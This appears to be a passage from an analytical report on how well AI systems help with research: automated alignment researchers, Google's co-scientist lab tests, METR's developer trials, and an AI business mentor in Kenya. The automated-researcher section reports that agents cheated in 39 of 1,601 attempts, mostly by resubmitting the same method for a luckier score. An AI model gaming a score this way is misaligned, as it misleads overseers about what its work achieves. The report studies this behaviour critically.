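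### Automated and human safety researchers

Researchers can avoid the wait for citations when they already know what they want to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and used its score to choose what to try next. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

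On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the agents hadn't merely learned to exploit the scoring.

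The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, each of which can involve more than 150 attempts, while the 20% is the average of six ideas from people who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method scored only about 20% higher than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores tends to be too high, so some of that lead may be luck.

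The scoring rule was also hard on the human researchers, who had only one attempt at each idea. The team combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. For three of the seven faults that people worked on, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's other abilities.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. This is a risk with any noisy score that an AI system can request repeatedly.

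Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. The results were similar, so having a person choose the approach added little on these problems. But people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. The team warns that the findings may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Choosing the question

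None of these experiments tests whether a model can find a problem worth solving. In the language task, someone had already decided that Zulu should count as much as Chinese. There may be good reasons for that, but a Researcher could only lose points by pursuing a different goal.

Jaffe and Sherburn made four of their tasks less clear-cut by hiding the validation data and the scoring method, so models had to develop their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to show that the drop is real. The experts didn't attempt this version, and their results might have fallen too. Even in this version, the models only had to work out how to measure progress towards a goal that someone else had set.

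The tasks also seem to require little originality. An AI system with web access compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature and found none with an important part that was entirely new. The human submissions had none either. Of these, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that progress may slow if further gains depend on more original ideas.

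Reports on broader research tasks are less encouraging. *NeuriCo*, an open-source system for automated research, ran its agents 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas over 20 weeks. The agents were good at reviewing literature, selecting data and honestly reporting null results, but its developers concluded that the agents couldn't judge research quality. These findings are compatible with the high scores on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, because an agent can run a sound experiment and report the result honestly without recognizing that the result isn't useful.

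Without an experimental score, researchers have to rely on expert judgement, as Baig and colleagues did for safety proposals. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a more demanding test, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote it grade the result. In the two cases tested, they gave the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, and objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. These graders know the question unusually well, but they may prefer their own way of answering it. The human researchers had also already chosen the question, so the agents didn't have to.

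## AI-proposed hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In biology, researchers can test an AI system's idea with an experiment instead of asking experts what they think. The best-known tests involve Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and experiments for a research goal written in plain language. Google announced the system in February 2025. The main paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Scientists tested some of the system's suggestions on leukaemia cells and miniature livers, and compared others with an unpublished finding about bacteria.

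Several suggestions worked, but it is harder to tell how much credit the system deserves, because scientists chose which drugs to test and only the liver study included rival candidates the system hadn't proposed.

### How the system ranks its hypotheses

The system runs many copies of Google's language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. Gottweis and colleagues describe a cycle with five main steps:

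1. One agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
2. A second reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A third runs a tournament between pairs of hypotheses, with a debate of several turns for the leading ones and a single comparison for the rest.
4. A fourth combines, simplifies or extends the leaders, and the new versions join the tournament.
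5. A fifth summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 and gains points by winning matches, which a language model judges. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning.

Across 203 research goals, Gemini's ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran, but this doesn't show that the later hypotheses were better. To compare the ratings with known answers, the team ran the system on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time.

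The paper's preprint, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), describes a harder test that uses open research questions and is based on 200 recent biology papers. The system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis without seeing the paper. The team calculated the chance that a correct idea had a higher review score than an incorrect one, which would be 50% if scores were random. It was 52% for the standard reviews and 60% for reviews that used the summary of recurring criticisms, so the reviews contained only a little information about which ideas were right.

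The experts' ratings are also weaker evidence than they first appear. Seven biomedical researchers supplied 15 difficult research goals. For 11 of these, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system wrote each output. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also written down their own best guesses, but only the AI tournament compared these with the system's hypotheses.

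In a larger exercise, nine cancer and blood specialists from one institution rated 78 of the system's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. They gave high marks on most criteria, and the ratings from two separate groups correlated at 0.745. However, a clinician had already removed the implausible proposals, which Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the marks. The specialists also had no human-written proposals for comparison.

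### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The first laboratory test was of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system paired 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer and scored each pairing from 1 to 5. The team kept pairings that scored at least 4 and also scored very highly in DepMap, a public database of which genes cancer cells need to survive. Oncologists then chose five drugs to test from the 30 ranked highest for leukaemia.

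In a second round, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia, without using DepMap or human feedback. Experts chose three from its ranked list. In a third round, the team tested seven drug combinations.

| Round | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs chosen from the top 30 | 5 | 3 slowed the growth of leukaemia cells |
| Drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 slowed growth |
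| Combinations | 7 | 2 worked better than expected in both cell lines, 4 in only one |

Gottweis and colleagues write in a figure caption that laboratory experiments verified all the system's hypotheses, but in their own results, four of the eight single drugs had little or no effect.

The most potent of the first five was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug. It halved growth in some leukaemia cells at a concentration of 2 nanomolar, while cells from a line without leukaemia needed a much higher concentration. But doctors had already tried binimetinib in leukaemia patients whose disease had resisted other treatments, and it had helped little. The system suggested giving it earlier in the disease, which cell experiments can't test. A cell experiment is much better evidence than a rating, but it gives only an early indication of whether a drug will help patients.

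KIRA6, the successful drug in the second round, also had mixed results. The table shows the concentration needed to halve growth in each cell line.

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

The team emphasises the promising 18-fold difference between KG-1a and TK6. In two of the four leukaemia lines, however, a dose that halved the cancer cells' growth would harm the TK6 cells more than the cancer cells. The paper reports results for the two failed drugs only in MOLM-13, where KIRA6 was also weak, so those drugs may have had less chance to succeed.

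For pairs of drugs, the team used a combination index:

combination index = d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂.

Here d₁ and d₂ are the doses that together produce a certain effect, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses each drug would need to produce it alone. If the combination needs only a quarter of each drug's solo dose, the index is 0.5. An index below 1 counts as synergy, meaning the drugs do more together than expected. The success rate for combinations is two in seven if synergy must appear in both cell lines, but six in seven if one line is enough. Researchers who choose the definition after seeing the results can therefore change the success rate substantially.

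### Why a success rate needs a comparison

Three of the five drugs succeeded, but with so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Even an exact rate would mean little unless we knew how often other drugs succeed.

Suppose two laboratories each let oncologists choose drugs from an AI system's list, and 60% of the chosen drugs work. Each laboratory also tests three comparison groups. An "ordinary list" is a random selection of approved drugs. All the figures are invented.

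| How the laboratory got the drugs | Success rate, laboratory 1 | Success rate, laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists choose from the AI list | 60% | 60% |
| Random draw from the AI list | 20% | 55% |
| Oncologists choose from an ordinary list | 55% | 15% |
| Random draw from an ordinary list | 10% | 10% |

The AI list raises the oncologists' success rate by only 5 percentage points in laboratory 1, where the oncologists account for nearly all of the success, and by 45 points in laboratory 2, where they contribute little. A paper reporting only the first row would look the same for both laboratories.

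The leukaemia study did not test drugs with low scores from the AI system, although it would have been fairly easy to test some that passed the DepMap filter. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the AI system contributed. The study's oncologists favoured drugs that act on several disease processes and already had supporting evidence, so they might have found good candidates on an ordinary list too. The DepMap filter may also have helped.

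The test may also have been easy to pass. Eight of the eleven drugs in the combinations could halve the growth of MOLM-13 cells on their own, and many cancer drugs kill cells in a dish. The eleven aren't a representative sample of cancer drugs, though, because they came from combinations proposed for leukaemia.

The system could be useful even if it only saved time. An expert clinician spent less than an hour describing the goal and about three hours choosing what to test. Gottweis and colleagues report that the scientists involved estimated the same work would otherwise have taken days or even weeks, but nobody timed a group of experts doing it without the system.

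### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study did compare the co-scientist's suggestions with a researcher's. Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that causes about a million deaths a year and has few treatments. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked the co-scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to the disease. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in these changes: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher and co-author, reviewed the literature and picked two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

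The team grew tiny liver-like structures from human stem cells and added a protein that causes scarring. The cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, carried a fluorescent label, so the researchers could measure scarring under a microscope. They added each drug together with the scarring protein, so the experiment tested whether the drug prevents scars but not whether it removes existing scars.

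| Target | Who proposed it | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | AI system | 1 | Less scarring |
| BRD4 | AI system | 3 | Less scarring with all three |
| DNMT1 | AI system | 1 | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No benefit |

Three drugs already known to reduce scarring also worked, which shows that the test could detect a real effect. The HDAC drug that worked was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment, so doctors already know a good deal about its side effects.

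This is better evidence of the system's own contribution than the leukaemia results, but it covers only five targets. If two of the five were certain to work and the AI system had picked its three at random, it would have picked both of those 3 times in 10. Counting drugs instead of targets would make the system's lead look bigger, but the three BRD4 drugs do much the same thing and shouldn't count as three separate ideas.

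One scientist's two choices are also a weak standard for human judgement. Peltz had good reason to choose EZH2, because blocking it had reduced liver scarring in two mouse studies. Results from either the mice or the miniature livers might not hold for human patients. A fairer comparison would have used three targets from each member of a panel of liver specialists, or targets drawn at random from all the proteins of this type for which drugs exist.

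Experts also chose from the system's output here, picking these three ideas from those it ranked highest, according to Gottweis and colleagues. The Digital Speaker's *AI ‘Superpowers’ or Just a Super Search Engine?* adds that researchers had already studied all the treatments the system identified. If so, the system deserves less credit for originality, but a list of neglected drugs that work would still be useful to a laboratory.

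Besides proposing the targets, the system suggested testing them with drugs and measuring gene activity in single cells to see how the drugs worked. The team did both, but the results for the targets don't show whether these experiments were better than what the team would have done anyway.

### An answer the laboratory already had

The third test needed no new experiment, because José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London already knew the answer. They study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell, but it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so finding the same cf-PICIs in very different species was puzzling.

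The laboratory had found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different phages, and that each tail gives them access to different bacteria. Before publishing this, the team asked the AI co-scientist to explain how cf-PICIs reach different bacteria. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's finding.

This is the cleanest of the three tests in one respect, because the right answer was fixed in advance and the system ranked the matching hypothesis first, so no expert had to pick it out of thirty. But the test covered only one question, and the people who asked it knew the answer, which may have influenced how they described the problem.

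The main dispute is over how much the system could have read. It received the team's 2023 paper about how these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. Imperial's account, *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, also lists private documents, submitted by hand, among the system's sources. Someone who already knows that cf-PICIs steal tails would need only a small further step to suggest that they steal them from several kinds of phage.

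However, the researchers had the same information and still took years to make that step. They had assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, and later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have succeeded because it did not start from the assumption that had held them back. Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credits the system with putting the bits together.

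Both sides could be right. Combining scattered findings is useful to a laboratory, but it is a different skill from proposing an idea that the literature barely hints at. The test also does not show how often the system would connect the wrong findings. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* compares the system's two days with the scientists' ten years, but the scientists spent much of that time on experiments that showed the answer was true, while the system only proposed it.

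A larger version of this test would be fairly cheap. Fifty laboratories could each submit an unpublished finding, a question and the documents that the system may read. Specialists from other laboratories would answer the same questions from the same documents. Without knowing who wrote each answer, judges could count how often each side's first answer matched the finding.

### Checks by outside scientists

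The people who ran these tests had a stake in the outcome. Google employees co-wrote both the main paper and the liver study, and Penadés and Peltz also co-wrote the main paper. Outside checks are therefore especially valuable, as an earlier case shows. In 2023 Google said that its materials-discovery AI, GNoME, had helped researchers make around 40 new materials. In a 2024 analysis cited by Griffin (2025) in *Google's latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London concluded that none of them was new.

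Outsiders have also audited Kosmos, an AI system that reads papers, analyses data and reports discoveries. *When AI Does Science* (2025) treats Kosmos's claims in radiation biology as hypotheses and compares them with null models, which show how strong a pattern could arise by chance. Suppose an AI system reports that the activity of five genes predicts how cells respond to radiation. An auditor can draw a thousand random sets of five genes and test how well each predicts the same response. If 300 of them do at least as well, the reported genes are not unusually predictive, however convincing the biological explanation. The audit found both promise and pitfalls in relying on Kosmos for hypotheses.

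This kind of audit needs few resources because it uses existing data, and it provides the random comparison that the leukaemia study lacked. It can show that a claim is no better than chance, but a claim that passes still needs a laboratory test.

Other successes come from the developers of such systems. Robin, a system described in *Nature* alongside the co-scientist, proposed treating an eye disease with a drug that nobody had suggested for it before. Nature Asia (2026) notes that treatments based on Robin's suggestions would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Google DeepMind's *accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* reports that Filippo Menolascina, a bioengineer at the University of Edinburgh, uses the co-scientist to look for drug combinations against MASH, a common liver disease.

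Google has since opened the co-scientist to individual researchers, and says in *Gemini for Science* that it is working with more than 100 institutions to validate its scientific tools. With so many users, the system will almost certainly produce some striking successes. To learn how often it is right, Google would also have to collect the failed hypotheses, which users have much less reason to announce.

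### What a convincing trial would look like

A better leukaemia trial would be possible with the same cells and equipment:

1. Before any testing, the team publishes the full list of drugs, the doses, the cell lines and the result that will count as a success.
2. The list contains the AI system's top-ranked drugs, the choices of specialists who had the same amount of time but no AI system, and drugs drawn at random from the same library.
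3. A colleague replaces the drug names with codes, so that the people who run the experiments and interpret the results don't know who proposed what.
4. The team publishes every result, including the failures, and another laboratory repeats the successes.

Blinding matters less when a machine measures cell growth, as in the leukaemia study. Gottweis and colleagues give this as their reason for not blinding those experiments. But people still decide whether to repeat an odd measurement and whether an uneven result counts as synergy, and they may favour a drug they expect to work.

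Drawing the random drugs from the same classes as the AI system's proposals makes the test harder and more informative. If the AI list is mostly cancer drugs and the random list mostly blood-pressure tablets, the AI list will do better just because it contains drugs already known to kill cells. Oncologists could also choose from a mixed list without knowing where each drug came from, which would separate the system's contribution from the scientists' selection.

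The smaller the difference the trial has to detect, the more drugs it has to test. If 60% of the AI system's drugs worked and 20% of the random ones did, about 25 drugs in each group would give a good chance of finding the difference. If 50% of the specialists' drugs worked, the trial would need nearly 400 in each group to show that the AI system's 60% was better. Robots can test that many drugs on cells, but probably not on miniature livers, which take weeks to grow.

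Even this trial would compare lists of drugs, not scientists working with and without AI. A laboratory might use a good list badly, or abandon a better project to follow it up. Measuring how AI affects scientists' work would take a randomised trial, like those researchers have run with software developers.

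## Software developers' sense of speed and their measured speed

Software development suits randomised trials because developers finish many separate tasks and can time each one. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down.

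### A coin flip for each task

The developers worked on large open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average they had contributed to their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer describes the task, which should take no more than two hours.
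2. The developer forecasts how long it will take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI.
4. The developer does the work while recording the screen, and usually a colleague reviews the code.
5. The developer reports the total time, including any changes after the review.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

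Such a small trial is workable because each task, rather than each developer, was assigned to be done with or without AI. Suppose METR had instead let eight developers use AI and barred the other eight from using it, and that developers' average times had a standard deviation of 40% of the mean. Even if AI had no effect, the two groups' average times would differ by about 40% or more in one such trial in twenty. When every developer works both with and without AI, differences between developers largely cancel out.

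Another strength of METR's trial is that developers described their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Earlier studies of real work counted lines of code or code submissions and found increases of 14% to 51%, but AI can raise these counts without developers getting more done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, but the extra lines didn't count as extra output because the tasks were fixed.

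In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) kept the task constant by giving 96 Google engineers the same one. They estimated that AI saved about 21% of the engineers' time, with a wide margin of error. They caution that the result may not hold for other work or other tools.

### The gap between felt and measured help

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

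change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The last column applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 46 minutes |
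| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured change in time runs from +2% to +39%, which only just excludes no effect. The developers' belief that AI saved them 20% of their time is far outside that interval, so the evidence that they overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

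The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI would make, and doing about fifteen tasks each did little to correct this. Nobody did the same task twice, so no developer could see how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI.

The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said AI made the work less tiring, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation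 and tests. A developer who sees the core working within minutes could easily underestimate the time needed to finish.

The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the results. But they expected AI to save time, so this bias would probably have hidden a slowdown rather than created one. The setting is a more important limitation, because these developers knew their code extremely well and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say that AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

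The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025 that developers have long since replaced. But better tools don't automatically make people better at judging how much time they save.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR's second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because developers avoided working without AI.

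Some developers declined to take part in METR's study. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining.

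An invented example shows what this does to the estimate. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI.

| Tasks | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary tasks | 120 minutes | 114 minutes | 5% |
| Three tasks that suit AI very well | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| All ten | 120 minutes | 89 minutes | 26% |

If the developer submits only the seven ordinary tasks, the trial will show a saving of about 5%, although AI would save 26% across all ten. The coin flip can't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that enter the trial. Adding more developers who hold back the same kinds of task would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

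Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they bias the comparison even among the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest ones, working without AI looks faster than it is.

Timing also became unreliable because many developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on something else while they wait. If the agent runs for forty minutes, it isn't obvious how many of those minutes should count toward the first task.

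*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates an overall time saving of 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. The higher estimates use assumptions chosen to favour large savings, to see how much selection might have hidden.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable but still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks. However, more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need many more developers to detect the same effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI, but the pay needed will rise as doing so becomes more painful.

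### Speed and value in surveys

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI, but they again rely on people's own sense of how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

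Both answers could be honest. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in an hour, an interactive chart that would have taken three days by hand. AI made that work much faster, but the researcher wouldn't have made the chart without it, and the chart may hardly benefit the project.

Neither figure is strong evidence of the real gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

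Companies have used such surveys to assess risk as well as for marketing. Anthropic used one in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from those models was very low.

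### Faster research at a whole company

METR later tried to measure the effect of AI on an entire company's research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

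The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of the released models alone could fit a single jump, but that those of the unreleased models show a sustained acceleration.

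METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is the weakest part of the public case. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

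Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR writes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had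 plausibly already crossed the threshold.

A randomised trial would have given better evidence about the cause, but it is hard to see how anyone could run one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, says developers' preference for using AI had already ruled out a trial to measure the gains reported in METR's survey. Even if Anthropic's staff had let a coin flip decide whether they used AI for each task, the trial would have measured how fast they finished tasks, not how fast the models improved. Many people contribute to each model, and there is no second Anthropic working without AI to serve as a comparison. METR therefore compared the company with its own past, and acknowledges that an unusually slow earlier period could exaggerate the recent speed-up.

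Individual speed and company progress are also different quantities. Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

increase in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

The true figure would be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job or if people write code they barely need. Research also requires computing power for experiments, which AI doesn't supply. Kwa cites a formula in which overall research speed is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold gain.

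Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be roughly ten times as productive for models to improve twice as fast, because discoveries get harder to find and training also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But Cotra's estimate is very uncertain, and the staff are reporting how much they feel AI helps them, which the 2025 developers misjudged.

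### From coding to planning and judgement

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa).

Completion time was a good measure in the 2025 trial because the projects had strict standards. A developer who submitted poor code usually had to fix it after review, and the repair counted towards the total. Nobody enforces such standards on most research plans. If AI helps the psychologist write the nap plan in an hour instead of a week, the measured time will fall sharply, even though the easy vocabulary test then wastes five months. Even for code, some developers in the second trial said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

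People are probably no better at judging how much AI helps them plan. The developers had clocks, working programs and reviewers, and still misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points. A researcher planning a study has much less evidence to judge by. People could also underestimate the help, since someone who spends an extra week arguing with an AI system may feel slowed down but end up with a better study.

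Randomly choosing whether each task is done with or without AI would also work less well for scientists. A scientist may plan only two or three studies a year, and an idea from an AI system during one can easily shape the next, even if that one is supposed to be done without AI. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI avoids this problem, but it requires far more people and gives them more reason to refuse to take part.

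Describing the tasks in advance kept the developer trial fair, but doing so in a trial of planning would leave out part of what AI might contribute. If an AI system persuaded the psychologist to drop the nap study for a better question, a trial that had fixed the nap study as the task couldn't record the benefit. To record it, researchers would have to assign participants to work with or without AI before the participants chose their questions, then wait months to compare their findings.

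## Advice followed up weeks and months later

Business owners are easier to follow up than scientists, because revenue and profit can show within weeks how a decision turned out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor and tracked their results for two months. They found no clear effect on average, but weaker businesses did worse with the mentor and stronger ones probably did better.

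### An AI mentor for Kenyan businesses

The team recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafes, and nine in ten made about $15 to $340 a month in profit.

The team randomly gave 322 owners access to the mentor, a version of GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp and that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization. People rarely read such guides, so the links served as a placebo. If only one group had received something, its members might have reported better figures just to please the researchers.

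Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four after it began. The team combined these figures into one index and registered in advance a plan to compare owners whose earlier performance was above the median with those below it.

| Owners | Effect of the AI mentor (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
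| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 3% to 4% higher |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | nearly 10% lower |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | about 15% higher |

The average effect could be zero or as large as that of training by people, which typically raises profits by about 10%. The loss among weaker owners is better established than the gain among stronger ones, as the interval for the gain includes zero. The difference between the two halves was 0.27 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.48).

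Comparing more subgroups makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. The team had also planned to split the owners by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and neither split showed a significant difference. Correcting for all three tests raised the p-value for the split by performance from 0.01 to 0.03, so that difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it either, because weak businesses in the control group had the same tendency to recover.

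These effect sizes are out of date because they come from a 2023 model. They also show only what the mentor added to the tools owners already had. In the team's survey, 36% of owners were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. This contradicts *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the team's article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, which reports that 80% had never used generative AI.

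### Which advice owners acted on

The team first proposed that weaker owners asked about harder problems. One question came from a shoe seller close to bankruptcy, and another from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion. The team scored each question by how closely it resembled a description of a business in serious trouble. Weaker owners' questions scored higher, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.10).

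The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives a different explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In the control group, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The mentor raised this share by 12 percentage points among weaker owners, but not among stronger ones. Stronger owners more often used the mentor to find something specific to their business. For example, an internet cafe started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

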